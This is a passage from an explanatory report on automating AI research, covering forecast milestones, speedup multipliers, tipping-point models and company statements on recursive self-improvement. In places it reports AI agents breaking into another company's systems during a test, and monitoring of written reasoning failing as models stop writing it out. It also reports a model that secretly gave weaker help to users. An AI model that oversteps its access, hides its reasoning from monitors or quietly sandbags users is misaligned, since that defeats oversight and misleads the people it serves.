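| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025; loosened in December 2025 | Do the best researcher's whole job; at first also 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents | Nothing the research depends on, though they may still set goals | AI alone matches a project whose researchers are all as good as its best |
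| Superintelligent AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025; restated in December 2025 | Exceed the best researcher by twice the best's lead over the median | As above | No agreed scale of research skill exists |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work, and whatever they choose to keep | It could automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation |
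| Artificial superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025; restated in December 2025 | Exceed the best people at cognitive tasks by twice the best's lead over the median | As above | It could do those remote jobs far better than the best people |
| Fully automated laboratory | No agreed definition; the top of Epoch AI's scale comes closest | Choose its own direction and build its successors | Nothing | Nobody intervenes between the choice of goal and the finished model |

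The table is ordered roughly from the lowest bar to the highest, but OpenAI's automated AI researcher could belong earlier or later, depending on how much supervision it needs.

### One project under each milestone

The team in the earlier example suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Epoch AI divides this kind of work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the trial, building the code and data, running the trial, analyzing the results and communicating them. With AI-assisted coding, a researcher has the idea and designs the trial, AI writes the script that assembles the data, and someone approves it.

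A research intern could take on a larger piece of the work. A researcher might ask it to train small models on three mixtures of training data and report which did best on a mathematics test. It would write the code, start the runs and prepare the comparison, probably with some correction along the way. The researcher would still have chosen to study the data, and would have to judge whether a small improvement was luck.

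An automated coder would take over building and running experiments for every project in the company, including repairing old, undocumented data pipelines. A superhuman coder would do the same work much faster, finishing what takes the best engineer a 40-hour week of coding in about 80 minutes. The experiments would still take as long to run as before, so researchers would spend most of their effort deciding which ones should get the chips.

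An automated AI researcher might be given only the goal of making the next model better at mathematics. It would devise and test a new data mix and report the result, and a supervisor would decide whether to use the mix in the final training run. A superhuman AI researcher could make that decision as well as the company's best person, or drop the data mix for a better idea, so the human researchers could leave without slowing the project. A superintelligent AI researcher would get far more out of the same chips, perhaps by finding a way to answer the same question with a much smaller trial.

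The two broadest milestones, top-human-expert-dominating AI and artificial superintelligence, mainly concern work outside AI research, so they would change little here. In a fully automated laboratory, though, no person would have asked for better mathematics.

### What the word "researcher" covers

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made the bottleneck argument against AI 2027. In the comments, the essay's writer discovered that the argument rested on a misreading. The writer had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that was superhuman at the work of people with that job title. But building a model also involves creating tests, collecting and cleaning data, hiring people to check it and building simulated environments for training, and some of this may need experts in fields such as health care. Ryan Greenblatt, who did not co-write AI 2027,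 explained that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest essential skill. He thought a superhuman AI researcher "has to be better than humans at basically everything except vision", and later softened this to being able to compete with the best experts at basically everything else. The essay's writer would never have guessed this from the name, and called it "a very bad term".

Lifland agreed that it was fair to ask for a list of the activities in scope. He said the authors meant to include everything that researchers and engineers at the leading companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out most of what other people do, mainly data collection. He admitted he had not put much effort into drawing the line, because he thought it mattered less than the critic supposed. He expected AI's skills to advance fairly evenly, and he regarded research taste as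 the key skill, one that carries over between fields.

He also doubted that coding would stay much easier to automate than research. A computer can often check the result of a task that takes a few hours. Coding projects that take months are more like research, with vague goals and few checks along the way, so an AI that could master them might be close to mastering research too. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic concluded that a superhuman coder would have to be close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can. The critic withdrew the bottleneck objection, but said that the broader definitions might push back the dates when AI would meet them.

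If Lifland is right that skills advance evenly, the misleading name does little harm, because an AI that is superhuman at the obvious parts of research will soon be superhuman at the rest. If he is wrong, a company could have what anyone would call a superhuman researcher and still be years from the milestone. Anthropic reported a gap between Claude's skill at carrying out experiments and its skill at choosing goals, which is some evidence that skills advance unevenly, though it comes from systems far below any of these milestones. The critic also asked for a full list of the activities that go into developing a new model. Epoch AI published the first serious attempt at one in June 2026, more than a year after AI 2027 had predicted when those activities would be automated.

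## How does a speedup multiplier work, and is there still a tipping point?

A company either has a superhuman coder or doesn't, but how fast AI would improve after that milestone is a matter of degree. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each milestone a number for this speed, called the progress multiplier. The values were 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. The multiplier has a value at every moment, even when no milestone is near, so people can disagree about whether it is 1.2 or 2 today.

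### What the multiplier measures

The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. The comparison is between two hypothetical copies of the leading AI company, each allowed to add only a little computing power. One uses AI in its research as usual. The other can't use AI to choose, design or code its experiments, but it can still run experiments on AI models and train new models on data that older ones generated. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

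Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the company without AI has the researchers that the leading company would have had if hiring had followed its past trend. They didn't use each company's actual staff, because a company could then raise its multiplier by firing people. They admitted that their solution was inelegant and asked for a better one. The definition also fails at very high multipliers, where AI may make discoveries that people would never make, however many weeks they had. Nobody can observe the company without AI, so every multiplier is an estimate.

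Researcher uplift is usually larger than the multiplier because it covers only the people, not the chips they share. Kwa, for example, goes from an uplift of 2.83 to a multiplier of 1.77.

Overall AI progress speeds up by less than algorithmic progress does, because it also includes gains from ever larger training runs, which continue whether or not AI helps with research. If algorithmic progress makes up half of all progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, and AI triples it, that half grows from 0.5 to 1.5, the other half stays at 0.5, and the total doubles. In general, the overall pace is multiplied by (1 − a) + a × m, where a is the share of progress that comes from algorithms and m is the multiplier on algorithmic progress. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues collected imply a share of about 45% or 58%, so the same tripling would make overall progress 1.9 or 2.2 times as fast.

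By their figures, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would cut the computing needed for a given result to a twenty-seventh in one year, instead of a third. Better chips and higher spending would still multiply computing by 3.75, so effective compute would grow about 100-fold in the year instead of 11-fold. Amdahl's law doesn't impose a ceiling here, because the gains from algorithms and from computing add up and neither holds up the other. A multiplier of 25 would make overall progress 13 times as fast if the new algorithms work equally well on any amount of computing, which some researchers doubt.

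### Nineteen years of work in under four months

To forecast the time from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take people working without AI on a fixed supply of chips. They then divided each estimate by the multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

They put the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher at 19 years of human work. They assumed that by the time AI matched the median researcher at a leading company, the field would have done about ten years of research at its 2025 pace. Another five years of research would bring AI up to the level of the best researcher, raising the total 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15. The next step is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more. It reaches 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than the 15 already done.

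Because each step multiplies the total, later steps take far more work than earlier ones. This is how the calculation accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. The multiplication also makes the result very sensitive to the first guess. If closing the gap between the median and the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years.

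At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of work would take about nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the multiplier would rise from 25 to 250 during the work. If it grows by the same proportion with each equal portion of the work, the first quarter takes about 53 days, the second 30, the third 17 and the last 9, for a total of about three and a half months.

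| Step | Work for people alone | Multiplier, from start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These figures are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation put the whole sequence at about a year, but the 80% range for the middle step alone runs from about two weeks to 56 years. Three professional forecasters estimated that the middle step would take one year.

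The multipliers themselves are no more certain. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which very fast coding could speed up research even though experiments take as long as before. For example, a company could put all its chips on its most valuable project, because that project would no longer have to wait for people to write code. It could also catch bugs before they wasted computing power. Multiplying their guesses for each effect gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they set aside because it felt too high. They acknowledged that this was a reason to suspect 5 was too high as well.

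They took the 25 from two other estimates, of 26 and 24. One started from how much six AI safety researchers thought they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The other started from guesses by five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how much faster progress would go with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the results were so close. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which came from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

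In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the forecast but withdrew none of its figures. They wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain, and that there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation. They also pointed readers to the AI Futures Project's new model.

### The threshold inside the curve

There is still a tipping point even if the speedup multiplier rises smoothly. Whether AI progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on two opposing effects, and the tipping point comes when one overtakes the other.

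Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in 12 months. The better algorithms give it better AI, which raises its research effort by, say, 80%. But the company has used up the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes 50% more work. It therefore takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.8 = 10 months. If the same thing happens each time, the following doublings take 8.3 and 6.9 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into the first six years.

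Now suppose that better AI raises research effort by only 30%. The next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.3 = 13.8 months, and the two after that take 16 and 18.4 months. Progress would be slower without AI, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. The tipping point is where the added effort exactly offsets the added difficulty, which in this example is a 50% increase in effort.

Nine economists worked out a general form of this condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, followed an improvement around a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort yields better algorithms. In its simplest form, their condition is

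c × u × r > 1

Here c is the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1% improvement in algorithms, and u is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in capability. The return to research, r, is the percentage improvement in algorithms that 1% more effort eventually produces, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further improvement of c × u × r percent. If that is more than 1%, each improvement leads to a larger one. In the example, the further improvement is about 1.45% when AI adds 80% to research effort and about 0.65% when it adds 30%.

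Cunningham and colleagues call the region beyond the tipping point "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would speed up even if the company added no people or chips. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026) that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, for example, uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so by his definition it begins at the tipping point.

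Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's certainty that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion. They argue that a laboratory could automate all its research without reaching the tipping point, because its progress would still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI improved.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived a closely related condition that makes it clearer why people could still be in the loop when it tips. His version of Yudkowsky's k is a reproduction number,

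R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much one more unit of AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, review and training into the next model. The σ (sigma) in the denominator is how much harder the extra unit makes further progress. If a is 10%, half the gain gets through and progress becomes 4% harder, R is 1.25 and gains grow from one model to the next. If overloaded reviewers let only a third of the gain through, R falls to 0.83 and gains die away. A company with many human reviewers who work efficiently could have a higher χ than a fully automated one whose results often fail.

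In Burtsev's model, the speed of progress equals a baseline rate multiplied by one factor for AI help and another for rising difficulty. Each further unit of capability raises the AI factor by χ × a and lowers the difficulty factor by σ, so progress speeds up when χ × a is larger than σ. The baseline rate, which stands for staff, money and chips, isn't part of that comparison, so a company could double its rate of progress by spending more and be no closer to the tipping point.

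A company could also pass the tipping point without noticing. A gain can multiply by at most R in one development cycle, the time an improvement takes to produce a better research tool. With an R of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, a small gain would need at least a year and a half to double, and until then the extra speed would look like ordinary progress. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether R is above or below 1.

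The loop also doesn't have to close inside a single company. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.6 of every gain through its own research and another 0.5 through what it learns from its rival. Each figure is below 1, but together they add up to 1.1. Burtsev's result means that a company could correctly measure its own feedback as too weak and still be part of an industry that had tipped.

Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback. He set the case without feedback so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, roughly when experts in recent surveys expect it, and chose the other values to show the range of possible behavior. The results illustrate the mechanism, and he did not offer them as forecasts.

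| Feedback strength (a) | Is R ever above 1? | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Briefly, before human-level AI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Yes, until partway to superintelligence | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Yes, until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback that never reaches the tipping point still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Even with the strongest feedback, R eventually falls below 1, because Burtsev assumed that any one approach to building AI has a limit and that progress becomes much harder near it. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start the process again.

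### How close AI research is to tipping

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the values in their condition and concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, as had the numbers of researchers and chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. The index has risen about 6.5 points each time effective compute has grown by a factor of about 2.7. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the tipping point if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

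To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At the time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported getting about four times as much done. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

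The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Kwa's central guess of 2.5 would give about 6% per point. Even this lower guess is for researcher uplift, so it overstates the effect on research as a whole.

But the 15% is no more certain than the 9%. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If that is right and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort for the same progress, the return to research is lower and the requirement is higher. The 9% is an average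 over more than a year, so if each point has become more valuable over time, as Cunningham and colleagues think, the latest ones are worth more than 9%.

So the calculation can't show which side of the tipping point AI research is on. In their METR note, the two economists called it "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". It is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, which is how the companies' research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and how much of their progress comes from AI. Outsiders can't work out either, but the companies could publish both.

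The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has similarly divided results. It simulates what happens after AI has automated all of AI research, if only the AI's research taste continues to improve. With the median settings, each doubling of the speedup takes about 20% longer than the last, so the loop falls short of the tipping point. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings become faster. Forecasters have been more doubtful about large effects in the near term. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. Tripling the growth rate would take a multiplier of 5, the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder, if computing continued to grow at its usual rate and algorithms accounted for half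 of progress.

### Would the loop run out?

Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same when they leave out AI's own contribution to the research. This pattern makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule one out, because no earlier product did the research for its successor.

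Researchers disagree about how much the AI's contribution adds. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it by how many times AI's research ability doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1, and their figures imply about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an influential earlier model of AI takeoff, estimated 2 in 2022 and later lowered this to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought the number was probably near or below 1 once they accounted for the need for chips and data. Even if it started higher, they expected it to drop below 1 before AI software had become ten times as efficient.

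Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the lower estimates mostly measure how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so would miss abilities that the old methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think the lower estimates are too low, and Davidson had already doubled his to allow for it. But it doesn't show that the right value is 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that number from their own guess that five years of human research would take AI from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

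The loop could also run for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a piece of software uses only half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Or AI may improve only part of the process. If two necessary parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. AI will probably help most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model, which takes expensive trials to test.

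Experiment compute is probably the most disputed limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that researchers with a tenth of the computing would progress at about 40% of their usual speed. They extrapolated that if every researcher worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, research would go about 7 times as fast. Skeptics expect a shortage of chips to slow research more than this. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to use changes in researchers' pay and chip prices to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

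Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer is research taste, the ability to choose valuable experiments. An AI that chooses experiments that are five times as valuable gets five times as much out of the same chips, even if each experiment takes just as long. The researchers they surveyed estimated that a company where everyone had the taste of its best researcher would progress about 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that the benefits level off near the top of the human range, and they guess that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. The survey doesn't support a number like that, because respondents were comparing colleagues. Beyond some point, even a perfect judge of experiments may have to run a great many of them to learn anything new.

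Computing may limit progress in another way. Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms had improved efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year in very large training runs but only 1.5 a year in small ones. Some improvements may therefore work only on larger computers. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. An AI that discovered much better algorithms would then have to wait for new data centers to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between large and small runs. Companies expected to have larger computers each year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that suited those computers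 and little reason to look for ones that did more with the same chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have strong reason to look for the second kind.

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which could relieve the shortage by paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could help push AI progress past the tipping point even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone. But data centers are slow to build, and the researchers note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

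They also consider it plausible that only some abilities would improve faster. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, mathematics and anything else that a computer can check, without becoming much better at the less well-defined work that makes up most of the economy. The tipping-point condition would then hold, but the effects outside AI companies could be modest for some time. The counterargument is that an AI working on narrow problems might find, for example, a way for models to learn from far less data, which would improve their other abilities too.

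An AI company could help settle the question about chips by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognize that this would be expensive, so they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a company that suddenly had thousands of AI researchers would have most of them waiting for chips.

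## How did automated AI research become a goal that companies announce?

Nobody knows whether automating AI research would push progress past the tipping point, but several leading companies are trying to do it, and since late 2025 they have presented it as a goal. The hope is as old as the warning, since Good opened his 1965 paper by arguing that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. For decades afterwards, AI could do little of the research, so nobody had reason to set a date for automating it.

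### OpenAI's two deadlines

Pachocki said on a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. A reporter for The Information wrote that such a system had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

A company that predicts what it will have built by a certain month is also telling its staff what to work on. The dates at first sounded like forecasts, but OpenAI later called the intern a goal it had announced. In March 2026, Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The project combined the company's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki described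 the intended result as "a whole research lab in a data center".

The same month, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved the models, according to ABC News. In older warnings, this decline in human involvement was itself the danger.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the research intern, "according to our measurements". The closest thing to a test of this claim is OpenAI's set of success rates, which rely on an AI system to judge whether agents completed researchers' requests. The rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so the figures are compatible with the claim, but an outsider couldn't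 use them to check it.

On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by Pachocki about the dangers of what it was building. The programmer Simon Willison called the day "RSI day at OpenAI", using the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, and guessed that the term was "their new AGI". Willison (2026) also noticed that OpenAI didn't explain the abbreviation in its post on its progress.

### Google adopts the term

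Google began to describe its work as recursive self-improvement in October 2026, around the public release of its Argon model. In a round-table discussion that Google shared on October 14, co-founder Sergey Brin said that researchers and models were now building the next version together and that the company was starting on the self-improvement loop. He cited the Flash models released before Argon as evidence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed these remarks from Business Insider in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). It also quoted Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement for Google's Gemini models. Jain wrote that the loop had sped up once the team that refines trained models began asking for a quota of Argon use instead of chips.

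Later that month Pichai told investors to expect "continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement) over the next 12 months, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited RSI with helping speed up the company's releases.

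Google's executives were using the term loosely. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Pichai whether the trend was cause for concern, Pichai replied that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and described loops in which agents help researchers with parts of building a model (Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*). According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now. Brin's claim and the report can both be right only if recursive self-improvement means AI helping people build the next AI, which Thickstun had said had been going on for years.

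Researchers at the leading companies don't all use the term "recursive self-improvement" as Brin does. In the same week as the round table, the company Gladstone AI published a report based partly on interviews with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the researchers it interviewed thought that recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months, although Brin had just said that Google was already entering it. So a company can announce what used to be a danger sign while describing something much milder than the process Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. Founders have also started companies to pursue recursive self-improvement, including one named Recursive Superintelligence.

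### The reasons companies give

Pachocki's main reason for pursuing automated research is competition. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) compared the present with 2017, when OpenAI had seen its results keep improving as it used more computing. The company then sought far more chips than it had planned to use and concentrated on the few lines of research that could make use of them. Pachocki regards automated research as another way to turn computing into intelligence. He wrote that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research".

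Pichai similarly told Kantrowitz that he expects the best models to be better at developing the next ones, so a company that settles for good-enough models would fall further behind with each generation. He said that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the company could use the chips for frontier AI. By this reasoning, each company's effort gives the others a reason to make theirs. If OpenAI and Google both believed that nobody else could automate research soon, the competitive argument would be much weaker.

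The companies also promise faster science. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit from it. Anthropic expects that systems able to do AI research by themselves would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. It warns, though, that many of the benefits would still arrive slowly, since even a very intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. But Pachocki wrote that OpenAI gives low priority to making its models better at mathematical research, although it could do so, because self-improvement and automated work on alignment seem more urgent.

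The most ambitious reason is the hope that automated researchers will make AI safe. Pachocki described two main ways to train a model to behave well, each with a weakness. A company can reward good behavior during training, but the model may behave badly in situations the training didn't cover. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against what OpenAI had taught them. Or a company can steer a model towards the better-behaved parts of the text it learned from. But if the company then trains it hard enough on very difficult goals, the model may learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

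OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this safeguard was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. He also thought that without help from more powerful AI, people were unlikely to understand soon how a model's training carries over to new situations, which is why he wanted an automated researcher that could work on the problem. He added that safety methods have often depended on general progress in AI. For instance, training on people's ratings of answers was key to making the early assistants behave well.

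One difficulty with this plan is that, as Pachocki wrote in his own essay, current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A company can easily measure whether a training program runs faster, but it is much harder to tell whether a model would keep its values if it believed nobody was watching. An automated researcher might therefore speed up work on making AI more capable well before it helped much with making AI safe. The Claude agents that made such quick progress on a safety problem in April had a scoring rubric written by people, and many safety problems have no such rubric. Pachocki acknowledged that alignment might not progress fast enough to keep ahead.

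He considered defense the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Other people's AI will be able to break into computer systems and may help create dangerous pathogens, so defenders will need capable AI. But this justifies speed only if defenders get the better systems first and can trust them. He warned against letting the argument become "an excuse for recklessness".

### Warnings from the same companies

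Anthropic's June essay had described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thought most likely given its evidence, AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and progress depends only on computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Anthropic was least certain about how safety would turn out in the third. Today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. If such a model builds the next one, it may pass on this fault, which could become more common and harder to understand over several generations until people lose control.

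Anthropic concluded that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to take part, and they would have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Each would also need to check that the others had stopped, because a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Checking is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

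The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In a September 6 post, OpenAI said it didn't yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement, and that its reasons for building an automated researcher did not necessarily justify pursuing "rapid RSI". Pachocki went further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry shared safety standards.

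Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". The same month Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

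### Is it inconsistent to pursue what one fears?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, thinks it is reckless for the companies to do this at all. He told the Associated Press that handing AI research over to AI was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different criticism, accusing Anthropic of inconsistency.

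Howard's complaint was about Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. According to its documentation, the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, and users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of its traffic. It said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development, but Anthropic could still use its best model to build new ones. Willison, who collected Howard's posts, noted that Anthropic walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers.

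Howard proposed that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier then could not advance "by definition". He doesn't want a slowdown, and meant only that companies asking for one should accept this rule. His argument fails because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and make the rival the company that had to stop. The rule would spread power more evenly, but it would not necessarily slow progress. His point about power is stronger, because Anthropic's policy would have reserved the fastest route to better AI for Anthropic while it was warning everyone else about that route.

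The usual reply is that companies are caught in a race that none of them can stop alone. A company might prefer that everyone slow down, but would rather everyone continue than slow down alone while less careful rivals carry on. It could then sincerely warn about the race and still take part in it. Pachocki made this distinction when he wrote that OpenAI's focus on self-improvement did not mean he thought greatly accelerating research was the right choice for researchers collectively. Anthropic similarly argued that a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants.

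That reply works only if a leading company's departure would make little difference to the others, which is doubtful. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, two companies passed the tipping point only because each learned from the other. If one stopped, the other's gains would fade. With many rivals, losing one would matter less. But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that others learn from and try to catch, so either could probably slow the field somewhat by stopping.

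The reply also assumes that a company would stop if the others did. Anthropic's offer depends on methods of checking that don't yet exist, so for now the company gives up nothing by making it. Letting in outside evaluators is more convincing evidence, because a company has to do it before its rivals do anything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

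Slowing one model doesn't necessarily slow research. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most advanced model. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analyzed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI, which published these figures, concluded that any discussion of pacing has to consider what happens to the freed chips.

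Companies can also answer that the AI they are pursuing differs from the AI they fear. OpenAI's goal is a researcher that works under human supervision, while the warnings mostly concern AI that improves itself without any. This difference is real and explains how OpenAI can describe an automated researcher as a way to keep people involved. But as Burtsev's model shows, a company can pass the tipping point without removing people from the process. Competition also gives companies a reason to reduce supervision wherever it slows them down. Pachocki called keeping people in the process the "core challenge" of automating AI research, so he was not assuming that OpenAI had already solved it.

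Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, had suggested changing the goal instead. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* called self-improvement "fraught with danger" and argued for improving people and AI together. Companies would train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, and would count improvement in the human researchers as part of the goal. Weston and Foerster also expect this to speed up AI research, so their proposal wouldn't reassure someone worried only about speed. But it would give companies a reason to keep people capable of judging the work, which a deadline for an automated researcher does not. Their goal is hard to set a date for, because it is harder to test whether researchers understand more than they did a year ago than whether AI can finish a three-day task.

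## How have company safety policies defined the threshold?

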